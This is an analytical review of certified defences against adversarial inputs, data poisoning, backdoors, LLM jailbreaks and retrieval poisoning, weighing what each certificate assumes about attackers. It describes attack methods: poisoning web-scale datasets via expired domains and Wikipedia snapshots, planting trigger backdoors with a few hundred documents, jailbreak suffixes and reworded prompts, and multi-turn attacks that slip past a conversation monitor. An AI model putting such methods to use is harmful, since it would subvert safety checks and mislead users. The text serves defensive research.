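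The certificate also assumes that all other features stay fixed. An attacker who guesses passwords slowly over several days, instead of in one burst, changes timing features. Li leaves these out because altering them takes sustained effort, but waiting may be easy for an attacker. Changes to packet sizes will often alter the flow rate too, so a real attack may fall outside the certified region even when every controlled feature stays within budget.

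Which features Li smoothed mattered less than the main comparison suggests. On CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B abstained on 68 per cent of inputs when Li added noise to every feature and on 8 per cent when only the controlled features were noisy, but the model had trained only on the second kind of noise. When Li trained models on noise in every feature, smoothing randomly chosen features worked about as well on average as smoothing the same number of controlled features. The advantage of smoothing the controlled features is that the certificate then covers changes an attacker can make.

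Other researchers doubt that intrusion detectors need this protection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients or easily query it, and that links between traffic features make computed changes even harder to carry out. It concludes that the practical threat is simple, blind changes to the traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that detectors are even harder to attack when their models keep changing.

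### How urgent are small-change certificates?

If attackers rarely compute small changes, defenders of these systems can reasonably give certificates lower priority. The evidence that they rarely do is suggestive but thin. Both intrusion papers cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that nobody has caught an attacker using gradients, so they don't independently confirm it. That claim rests largely on one company's uncertain cases from one month in 2022, and on the views of practitioners who may not notice successful attacks.

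The size of common attacks is a bigger problem for certificates than rarity. Rarity would be a weak objection on its own, since people also insure against rare events, and a certificate covers small changes however the attacker finds them. But cropping a logo, re-encrypting a program or spreading an intrusion over several days takes an attacker very little effort, and all three fall outside the certificates. Certifying every file to 137 bytes would not make any of these methods harder.

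When a defender blocks the simple methods, attackers move to the next easiest, which may be a computed attack. Gmail already rejected files named as Windows programs and sent files named as PDFs to the right scanner. A published router that read only 1,536 bytes then became an attractive target, so Google had good reason to make it harder to fool with small changes. The defence it adopted has no certificate but adds less than a microsecond per file. RS-Del needs a thousand or more runs of its network for each file, which is a heavy load for a service that scans billions of emails a day.

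## What if the attacker can change the training data?

An attacker who can add material to a model's training data can influence what the model learns, which is known as poisoning, and may not need to alter the input. The certificates described so far take the trained model as given, so they hold equally well for a poisoned model. Cullen and colleagues focus on altered inputs and treat backdoors, which a hidden trigger activates, as a separate class of attack. Certificates against poisoning give the number of changes to the training data that could be made without changing an answer, but the defender does not know how many changes the attacker made.

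### Splitting the data and counting votes

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave the first certificate against an attacker who can add or remove any training items. The defender splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each part, and returns the answer with the most votes. A poisoned item is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 50 models vote on a picture, 35 for "stop sign" and 15 for "speed limit". In the worst case, each poisoned item makes one model switch from the first answer to the second, which cuts the lead by two. After nine items the vote is 26 to 24, and after ten it is 25 to 25. Levine and Feizi give a tie to the class that comes first in a fixed list, so "stop sign" survives ten poisoned items if it comes before "speed limit" and nine if it does not. If n₁ is the winner's count and n₂ the runner-up's, the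 certified number of changes is

ρ = (n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With more classes, the defender works this out for every rival and takes the smallest result.

The proof requires each model to depend only on its own part of the data. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each picture to a part by the sum of its pixel values, so that adding one picture cannot move another. They also sort each part before training and fix the random seeds. The certificate uses an exact count of the votes, so it has no sampling error, unlike certificates from randomized smoothing. Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, and may affect two parts. A certificate for nine changes therefore covers only four altered pictures.

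The attacker may have changed the data before the 50 models trained on it. If the attacker made at most nine changes, the clean data would also have produced "stop sign", but the votes don't show the defender how many changes were made. An attacker who places one effective item in every part could in principle get a unanimous wrong answer with a certificate for 25 changes. Anyone who knows the rule for assigning images to parts can easily choose an image's part, since brightening a few pixels changes the sum that the rule uses.

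The next table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The certified number is the size of the largest attack at which at least half the test pictures are still classified correctly and certified.

| Data | Training items | Models | Accuracy with no attack | Certified changes | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
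| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 0.010% |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 0.051% |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 0.010% |

With k models, the certificate can cover at most k/2 changes to the training data. Covering more changes requires more models, each trained on less data. Digits are simple enough that a model trained on 20 of them is right half the time. On CIFAR-10, however, going from 50 models to 250 made the individual models so much less accurate that the certificate covered fewer changes.

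The defender can certify far more by assuming a weaker attacker. If the attacker can change labels but not pictures, every model can first learn from all the pictures without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. Levine and Feizi certified 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 this way, with 89.0 per cent accuracy. Their certificate does not cover an attacker who adds pictures.

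Better voting schemes may not help much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) enlarges the certificates by reusing each training example in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, no defence with N training examples can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. Splitting the data into N/n parts already gets within a constant factor of that limit. If the conjecture is true, large improvements will have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

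### How much can an attacker plant?

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could get material into datasets that developers use. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. When one of the web domains expires, whoever buys it can choose which pictures later developers receive. An attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 41,000 pictures, for $60. The researchers bought several such domains, returned an error message instead of pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

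They then simulated an attack on their own copy of the data. Replacing 1,000 pictures, 0.00025 per cent of the total, made a newly trained model mislabel a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. The attacker could not edit the captions, so the researchers chose to replace pictures whose captions already suited the attack.

Wikipedia has a different weakness. Developers train on its official snapshots, which copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. The snapshot keeps the edit even if moderators undo it within minutes. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles this way, though they expect editing limits and bans to prevent poisoning on that scale.

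An attacker may need to poison only a tiny fraction of a language model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Training on 250 such documents made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which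 would make large models harder to poison.

Partition and vote can cover these attacks only with at least two models for every added item, or four for every altered item. The next table applies that rule, assuming that every vote is unanimous.

| Attack | Models needed | Data left for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 41,000 altered pictures in LAION-400M | 163,000 | 2,500 pictures |
| 1,000 altered pictures in LAION-400M | 4,000 | 102,000 pictures |
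| 6.5% of Wikipedia articles altered | One for every 4 articles | 4 articles |
| 250 documents added to the 13-billion-parameter model's data | 500 | 520 million tokens |

If the attacker alters a fixed share f of the dataset, each model gets at most 1/(4f) items, whatever the dataset's size. For f = 0.01 per cent that is 2,500, far too few for a model that has to connect pictures with captions. Assigning pictures to parts by web address would double the figure, because someone who buys a domain cannot change the address list, so an altered picture would stay in its part. Assigning them by domain name might do better still, because a purchased domain could then spoil only one model, however many pictures it held. The certificate would then be measured in domains.

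This defence works better against a fixed number of poisoned documents than against a fixed share of the data. At Souly and colleagues' ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 520 million tokens are enough for a model of only 26 million parameters. But if the threat stays at 250 documents while the data grows to 10 trillion tokens, each of the 500 models gets 20 billion tokens, enough for a billion parameters.

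### How far the comparison goes

The 250 documents were enough to poison one undefended model, whereas a certificate gives a number of documents that cannot change a vote. The proof assumes that a single document can ruin a model, yet 100 documents were too few to plant Souly and colleagues' backdoor in a model of any size they tried. If each voting model also took about 250 documents to poison, an attacker would need around 63,000 to spoil 251 of the 500 models. There is no proof that this holds for the small models in such a vote, but the certificate is probably very cautious.

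The backdoor was also an easy one, and Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of an existing model so that it would obey harmful requests containing a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Further clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

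*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters survived three later stages of clean training, including reinforcement learning. The poisoned models almost never showed the planted behaviour without the trigger, so ordinary tests would miss it. However, poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, over 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model. A trial also counted as a success if any of 32 attempts triggered the behaviour, and one of the two ways of writing the poisoned documents worked much less well. The study therefore does not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a lasting backdoor.

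Voting is harder to apply to text than to labels. A language model chooses each token based on the previous ones, so if one vote picks a different token, the input to every later vote changes. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) argues that a defender often needs only a narrower guarantee, and calculates how many poisoned items an attacker would need to make the system produce a particular harmful word or phrase. The defender must then name the harmful phrase in advance, which adds another assumption about the attacker.

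There is also no evidence that anyone has carried out the attacks on image datasets. Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for pictures that had changed when their domains changed owners, and found no malicious cases. Publishers of six datasets have since added digital fingerprints of the original pictures so developers can discard any that have changed. This stops the purchased-domain attack completely, but harmless resizing also changes the fingerprint. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their fingerprints.

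### The defender who knows the true centres

Filtering out suspicious items before training is the more common defence, and it can also come with a guarantee. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) call a defender who knows the true centre of each class (the average of its clean examples) an "oracle". This defender discards any training point too far from its class centre, or too far along the line joining the two centres, and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker can add any points that pass the filter.

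To bound the damage, the method repeatedly finds the permitted point on which the current classifier does worst, then adjusts the classifier to reduce that loss. This gives an upper limit on the loss and an actual attack that often comes close to it. The limit applies to the classifier's overall error, not to individual answers. It is also approximate, because it assumes that the classifier does about as well on new data as on its training data and that the filter removes little of value.

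Steinhardt and colleagues tested this on two image tasks, distinguishing the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish, with poisoned points equal to 30 per cent of the clean data. They then replaced the oracle with a defender who has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data.

| Task | Error with no attack | Known centres: worst attack found | Known centres: certified limit | Estimated centres: error under attack |
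|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1% | 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | 1% | 4% | 10% | 22% |

A certified limit of 7 per cent gave no protection to a defender who followed the same rule without knowing what the oracle knew. The distance rule is fairly hard to corrupt on its own. If poisoned points equal a fraction e of a class, they can pull its estimated centre towards themselves, but they can then sit at most 1 + e times the permitted distance from the true centre. The line rule is easier to corrupt. The poisoned points pulled one centre sideways, which turned the line, and the filter then let through points well over on the other class's side.

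With 5 per cent poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image tasks using estimated centres. On IMDB film reviews, however, 3 per cent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent even when the defence used the true centres. The reviews have nearly 90,000 word features, most of them irrelevant, which leaves an attacker plenty of room to add poison that passes the filter.

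Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then attacked five filters fitted to the poisoned data, with at most 3 per cent poison. Two of the filters were the rules about centres. The other three discarded, respectively, points far from their nearest neighbours, points that a first classifier fitted badly, and points that did not share the data's main patterns. The attacks got past these three by putting the poison in tight clusters, so that each poisoned point had close neighbours and the models behind the other two filters tended to fit the poison. For a two-class linear classifier, poison at two locations can do as much as a more scattered attack. Error rose from 3 to 24 per cent on Enron spam emails, from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB and from 1 to 8 per cent on dogs and fish, but hardly changed on the digits.

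Koh and colleagues ran each filter on its own, while the 2017 guarantee combined the two rules about centres. This may explain why the error on dogs and fish rose at an amount of poison that the guarantee covered. Their attacker also had unusual advantages, including knowledge of the clean data, the test set and the defender's training method. Steinhardt and colleagues had already warned that their limits were for comparing defences at the design stage, because computing them requires the clean data, which a deployed defender presumably lacks.

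### Backdoors and the size of the trigger

Partition and vote also gives limited protection against backdoors. If an attacker has changed no more than the certified number of training items, the system gives a picture with a trigger on it the same answer that cleanly trained models would give. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that calling this protection assumes the trigger has no effect on a cleanly trained model. An adversarial patch breaks that assumption because it can mislead a clean model too.

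Under a stronger guarantee, the poisoned system would give the triggered picture the same answer that the clean system gives the original picture. Such a certificate has to limit the size of the trigger. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets separate limits on the number of training items altered, the change to each item's features, the change to its label, and the change to the input at test time.

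Their defence extends randomized smoothing to both training and prediction. The defender draws a small random sample of the training data, adds noise to it and to the input, trains a model and records its answer. The defender repeats this thousands of times and takes a vote. A bound on the f-divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, limits how far the attacker's changes can move the vote. Earlier methods needed a new derivation for each combination of noise and attacker, but this framework bounds the divergence for each component and combines the bounds.

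An invented example shows the gain, using total variation, the simplest of these measures. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the attacker has altered 300 of 60,000 training items, each by at most 1.0 in ℓ2, but not the labels or the input. Each model trains on 100 randomly drawn items with noise of σ = 0.5.

1. A sample contains no altered item with probability 0.61, one with probability 0.30, and two with probability 0.08.
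2. If a sample contains s altered items, the noise hides them in part, and the total variation is 2Φ(√s/(2σ)) − 1. That is 0 for none, 0.68 for one and 0.84 for two.
3. Averaging over all possible samples gives 0.28, so the attacker can have changed the winner's share of the vote by at most 28 percentage points.

With two classes, the answer is safe if the winning class has more than 78 per cent of the vote. Without noise, one altered item could ruin a model completely, so the bound would be the 39 per cent chance of drawing at least one altered item, and the winning class would need more than 89 per cent of the vote. Rose and Oprea mainly use sharper measures than total variation.

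Their method was tested on telling 1 from 7, with changes of up to 1.0 allowed to each altered training item and to the input. It kept certified accuracy above 45 per cent when the attacker altered 2 per cent of the training data. An earlier method called RAB, which adds noise to the whole training set without sampling from it, certified almost nothing when the attacker altered more than 0.5 per cent. But a limit of 1.0 is small for a trigger, since the white square that Lorenz and colleagues used has an ℓ2 size of 4 on a black corner.

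The benefit of adding noise shrinks quickly as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. On MNIST, once the attacker could change each training item by 2.0, noise gave hardly any advantage over random sampling alone, whose guarantee covers arbitrary changes to the items. Adding noise to the labels helped only on tasks with two classes. The defender also has to train 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, which is infeasible for large models.

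The framework doesn't cover several kinds of attacker. It assumes the attacker can replace training items but not insert or delete them. It therefore covers someone who buys a web domain and replaces its pictures with ones that differ little from the originals, but not someone who adds 250 new documents to the web. A printed sticker or a phrase of several words will usually exceed the trigger budget. Because the defender has to run the sampling and training, the certificate also doesn't protect against a supplier who trains the model and delivers it with a backdoor already inside.

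## How do certificates for language models depend on the attacker's behaviour?

A limit on the size of a change works for photographs because a very small change leaves the picture showing the same thing. Text has no comparable limit. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence, while an attacker can replace every word of a request without changing what it asks for. Edit distance, the measure behind the byte-deletion certificates for malware, counts edits but doesn't measure how they affect the meaning.

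Many attackers also have no reason to keep a change small. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request that its safety training should make it refuse. The attacker writes the prompt, so they don't need to hide the change from anyone. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can easily spot the computed strings that jailbreak models, and that such a string can be longer than the request it accompanies.

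Certificates for language models therefore limit something other than size, such as the number of tokens the attacker adds or the number of documents the attacker controls. The certificate for SmoothLLM, a defence based on voting, instead assumes that the attack stops working once a few of its characters change.

### Erasing what the attacker added

Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, puts a safety filter in front of the language model to classify prompts as harmful or safe. In its simplest form, the defender runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on until d tokens are gone. If the filter classifies any of these versions as harmful, the defender rejects the prompt.

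Suppose the filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker adds 12 tokens after it. If d is 20, one of the 21 versions checked has exactly those 12 tokens removed. That version is the original request, so the filter flags it, even though the defender doesn't know which version is the original. This works for any 12 tokens, however the attacker found them.

The guarantee covers only harmful requests that the filter flags when nobody has added anything to them. Certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, whatever the value of d. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to act as a filter, caught 92 per cent of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained on 400 of the requests, caught all of the remaining 120. A perfect score on 120 requests is consistent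 with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5 per cent. The requests are also short and direct, averaging 16 tokens. A filter that flagged everything would also have a certified accuracy of 100 per cent, so the figure means little without the accuracy on harmless prompts. With d = 20, Llama 2 passed 97 per cent of harmless prompts and DistilBERT passed 98 per cent.

The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker can add tokens. The table gives this number for a received prompt of 40 tokens.

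| Where the attacker may add tokens | d = 2 | d = 6 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 80 | 226 | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | 821 | 4.6 million | 620 billion |

For scattered tokens, the DistilBERT filter took 0.32 seconds per prompt at d = 2, 4.59 at d = 4 and 28.11 at d = 6. These times are for harmless prompts averaging about 14 tokens, and real prompts are often far longer. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has nearly 30,000 versions to check for a single block of up to 30 tokens. Each extra check also gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. Kumar and colleagues found that checking a random 30 per cent of the versions still caught over 90 per cent of suffix attacks, but checking only a sample gives no guarantee.

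Erase-and-check rejects a prompt if any version of it with tokens erased looks harmful. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same versions could certify at most d/2 added tokens, so the one-sided rule at least doubles the number that can be certified. But the rule doesn't protect against an attacker who wants a harmless prompt rejected. They consider this attack implausible because users don't want refusals, which is right when the user writes the whole prompt. But many prompts now include emails or web pages written by other people, and one harmful sentence at the start of such a text could make the system refuse the whole prompt, much as small changes to an image can force a certified classifier to abstain.

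### A vote that assumes fragile attacks

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing to prompts. The defender makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes a share q of the characters in each. The language model answers every copy, and a separate judge decides which answers are harmful. If more than half are harmful, the system returns one of those, and otherwise it returns one of the others.

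The guarantee rests on a property of the attack called k-instability. An added string, or suffix, is k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. The probability of a successful defence then follows in three steps:

1. Each copy has M = qm changed characters, where m is the length of the prompt.
2. Let α be the probability that at least k of those M characters fall in the suffix. This is also the probability that the copy fails to jailbreak the model.
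3. The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies fail, which has probability Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N.

The theorem assumes that even the worst permitted change fails, which an image certificate proves. An attacker who finds a string that survives k changes has broken no limit, but the guarantee doesn't apply to that string. Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying" and support it with measurements on GCG, an automated attack that appends a computed suffix. Changing 10 per cent of the suffix's characters could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1 per cent.

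In *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (November 2025), Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured how the attack success rate falls as more characters change, using Llama 2 and Vicuna, two open models with seven billion parameters each. The rate falls quickly and then levels off above zero. For GCG against Llama 2 with randomly replaced characters, their fitted curve after i changes is 0.292e^(−0.376i) + 0.013, which levels off at about 1.3 per cent. Strict k-instability is therefore false even for the attack that inspired it. They replace it with (k, ε)-instability, under which a copy with at least k changed characters in the suffix may still jailbreak the model with probability up to ε.

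### One guarantee with numbers

Kumarappan and Mehrotra consider an organisation that wants a defence success probability of at least 95 per cent and accepts ε = 0.05. Their fitted curve drops below 0.05 at 5.49 changes, so k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and q is 10 per cent, so each copy has 24 changed characters, on average 10 of them in the suffix.

At least six land there with probability 0.978. Under the strict assumption every such copy is harmless, so α = 0.978, and with ten copies the defence fails about once in 44 million attempts. Under the relaxed assumption the attack may still succeed on 5 per cent of those copies, so α = 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929, and the defence fails about once in 48,000 attempts. Two copies would be enough to meet the 95 per cent target, because a tie counts as a success for the defender.

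The exceptions make little practical difference. The value of k matters far more, as the same calculation shows for attacks that survive more changes.

| k | α, strict | α, relaxed | Defence success with 10 copies, strict | Defence success with 10 copies, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97.8% | 92.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 86.3% | 82.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 58.2% | 55.3% | 80% | 75% |
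| 12 | 25.5% | 24.2% | 8% | 7% |

If an attack tolerates 11 changed characters instead of 5, the guarantee falls from near certainty to almost zero. Adding copies then lowers it further, because the vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy. The type of change also matters. When the changed characters form one continuous block, Kumarappan and Mehrotra fit a curve that falls more slowly, to a floor of 4.3 per cent. On that curve, ε = 0.05 requires k = 28, but only 24 characters change in each copy, so there is no guarantee.

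Another problem is that the theorem requires each individual suffix to fail at least 95 per cent of the time after k changes, whereas the fitted curve is an average over many attack prompts. If one prompt in 20 survived every alteration and the rest never did, the average success rate would still be 5 per cent, but that one prompt would get through however many copies voted. If an organisation accepts a 95 per cent chance of blocking each attempt, an attacker who submits the same prompt 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once, because each attempt uses fresh random changes.

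SmoothLLM was built to stop GCG, and in experiments by Robey and colleagues it cut GCG's success rate from 98 per cent on Vicuna and 51 per cent on Llama 2 to below 1 per cent. A version of GCG adapted to the defence did no better than the ordinary one. With q = 5 per cent and 20 copies, the defence lowered Llama 2's accuracy on one set of common-sense questions from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent. Against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewords the request, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found the same weakness in their curves, where PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher. They conclude that defending against PAIR needs a larger k or a larger ε, and both weaken the guarantee.

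### Attacks that reword the request

In August 2026, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defences against jailbreaks written in ordinary, fluent language. The harmful intent of these prompts is in the meaning of the whole text, so there is no added string to remove or disturb. The researchers collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. A classifier judged whether each answer complied, and people checked a sample of its verdicts. Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down each defence's main assumption and the pattern of failure they expected if it was false.

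The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded in the single-message tests. Perplexity measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model.

| Defence | Assumption | Mean of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3 | 24 | 56 | 0 |
| SmoothLLM | A few changed characters break the attack | 15.2 | 38 | 49 | 4 |
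| Erase-and-check | Removing final tokens exposes a harmful request | 13.2 | 20 | 43 | 11 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Masking words and refilling the gaps removes the attack | 10.7 | 36 | 28 | 0 |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewording removes the attack | 16.0 | 32 | 62.5 | 1.5 |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks are unusual text | 11.5 | 11 | 52 | 5 |

No defence lowered the mean by more than 2.7 points. Erase-and-check had an overall success rate of 13.16 per cent whether the researchers removed an average of 40, 118 or 198 tokens. They had predicted this for prompts with no harmful core to uncover. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records. Rewording the prompt, or masking words and refilling them, tends to restore the attack because these methods are designed to preserve meaning. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so the choice of model mattered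 more than the choice of defence.

Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make models less safe, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their main example is Phi-4, whose rate rose from 24 to 38 per cent under SmoothLLM (p ≈ 0.03). This is one of 30 comparisons between a model with and without a defence, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. Rates also rose under defences that only block prompts, which cannot make a model comply more often. DeepSeek-R1 went from 0 to 11 per cent under erase-and-check, and Gemma 4 went from 0 to 5 per cent under the perplexity filter. Those rises must come from variation between runs or from the test setup, and the same could be true of part of the rise for Phi-4.

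The sixth defence monitors a conversation and stops it when evidence of harm builds up. Its stopping rule provably detects an attack as quickly as possible, provided that the harm score of each message tends to rise once the attack begins. Pratap and colleagues spread requests over four messages that each looked innocent. Of 6,000 conversations, 42.1 per cent ended in a jailbreak. The monitor flagged 12.1 per cent of the jailbroken conversations and 15.1 per cent of the others. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-message attack, was jailbroken in 75.7 per cent of its conversations. The monitor's designers had reported 93 per cent success on their own benchmark, but they had not specified how to add up the evidence, so the auditors chose the stopping rule that failed here.

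### What the defenders can answer

None of these results contradicts a theorem, and Pratap and colleagues agree that the certificates guarantee nothing where their conditions fail. The audit used only reworded prompts, so it doesn't test whether SmoothLLM and erase-and-check work as published against suffixes. The prompts were not designed to beat any particular defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

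The erase-and-check theorem holds for any harmful request that the filter flags, including a reworded one. A defender who trains the filter to flag more reworded requests therefore extends the guarantee to those requests with up to d tokens added. This is useful, but it leaves the hard part, recognizing harm in fluent text, to a filter that has no certificate. Kumar and colleagues defer certificates that cover changes to the request itself to future work.

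Defenders can also reword prompts instead of randomly changing their characters, as in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024). In that paper's experiments on three models and three attacks, the method balanced safety and usefulness better than rival defences. But it has no formal guarantee, and it had the highest mean attack success rate in the 2026 audit's single-message tests. The perplexity filter's designers had warned that it fails on prompts that people write by hand.

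Of the defences with theorems, SmoothLLM has the least well-supported certificate. Its strict assumption is false for the attack it was designed to counter, and its relaxed assumption holds on average for the pairs of model and attack that have been measured. Erase-and-check's certificate requires no measurements of attacks and covers every attack that adds at most d tokens.

### Limiting the number of documents

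Certificates for retrieval systems cover malicious text whatever it says, so rewording it does not help an attacker. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents, often the web, and gives the most relevant passages to a language model, which uses them to answer. An attacker who plants a passage among the results can dictate a false answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG, which assumes only a limit on the number of passages the attacker controls. The language model answers from each passage separately, so a malicious passage can corrupt only the answer based on it, and the system then combines the answers.

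For multiple-choice questions, the system combines the passages' answers by a simple vote. Suppose it retrieves ten passages and the attacker plants one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked and leaves nine clean passages. If six of these support one answer and two support another, the planted passage can narrow the count only to 6 to 3. The answer is safe whenever its lead among the remaining clean passages exceeds the number of planted ones.

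Free text is harder because two correct answers can use different words. One of RobustRAG's methods counts keywords, and each passage's answer can add only one to a keyword's count. The model then writes a final answer from only the frequent keywords. Certifying a question requires generating an answer for every set of frequent keywords that the attacker could produce and keeping the worst. The other method adds up the model's probabilities for each possible next token across the passages. One planted passage can raise a rival token's total by at most 1, so with the simplest settings a token is safe if its lead exceeds the number of planted passages. This has to hold for every token of the answer.

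Xiang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B with one planted passage out of ten and certified 71 per cent of multiple-choice questions about current events. Accuracy without an attack was 81 per cent. When the current-events questions required short written answers, keyword counting certified 38 per cent, and accuracy without an attack was 71 per cent. On another question set, these figures were 26 and 61 per cent. Each set had only 100 questions, so the margins of error are several points. In tests with actual attacks, defended systems gave the malicious answer at most 15 per cent of the time, compared with more than 90 per cent for some undefended systems. The defence took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

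These percentages describe a test set, because the certification procedure needs the clean passages and the correct answer, and a deployed system has neither. With a simple vote, the deployer could still check an answer from the passages received, using the same rule that certifies a vote among models with poisoned training data. If the winning answer leads by more than twice the number of planted passages, the clean passages would have given the same answer. The deployer again has to guess that number.

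Xiang and colleagues argue that the number of malicious passages is small in web search because the search engine is trustworthy and an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. But the certified share falls as the number of planted passages grows, and reaches zero at five out of ten. For a particular question, certification can fail with fewer, since no method can help once malicious passages outnumber the useful clean ones. Attackers can choose questions that few other pages discuss, and one person can own several websites, so ten passages may not come from ten independent sources. Later work has kept to small numbers. *PRA-RAG* (2026) assumes by default that the attacker controls one passage out of eight (20 per cent, rounded down).

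RobustRAG's certificate covers only what happens after the search. Xiang and colleagues suggest adding a defence at the search stage to reduce the number of malicious passages before the vote.

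## What use is a certificate to a defender who lacks this information?

A defender who has to guess the attacker's norm, budget or number of planted passages can still prove some things that testing cannot show. Mangal and colleagues make the fullest case that these proofs are worth having, but concede that the practical effect of the research is unclear. Companies deploy models that adversarial examples can fool, and few have adopted certified defences.

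### The case for certifying small changes

The main argument for certificates is that they end the cycle of attack and repair. Accuracy against known attacks can only fall as researchers find new ones, but no later attack within the stated norm and budget can reduce certified accuracy.

Mangal and colleagues also call resistance to small input changes a minimum requirement for security-critical work. They are right that a model isn't secure if invisible noise can change its answer, but a defender whose system is still open to easier attacks, such as cropped logos on phishing pages, has more urgent problems to fix.

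Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can formally specify every change that preserves an input's meaning. No certificate will therefore cover everything a person would regard as the same picture. A developer could train a second model to predict whether two pictures show the same thing, but an attacker could fool both models at once, making the certificate false. Norms are at least exact, and their mathematics can be reused to certify against other changes, such as rotations up to a given angle. This explains why researchers keep to norms, although attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the changes that norms describe.

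Some of the claimed benefits do not depend on attackers. Mangal and colleagues describe a model that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. A model whose answer changes with faint noise has a similar fault, because it relies on patterns unrelated to the object. Mangal and colleagues also cite work on machines that steer by camera, where vision models tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were robust, and more accurate vision allowed stronger safety proofs for the whole machine. A developer can therefore use certified accuracy as a measure of quality without making assumptions about an attacker.

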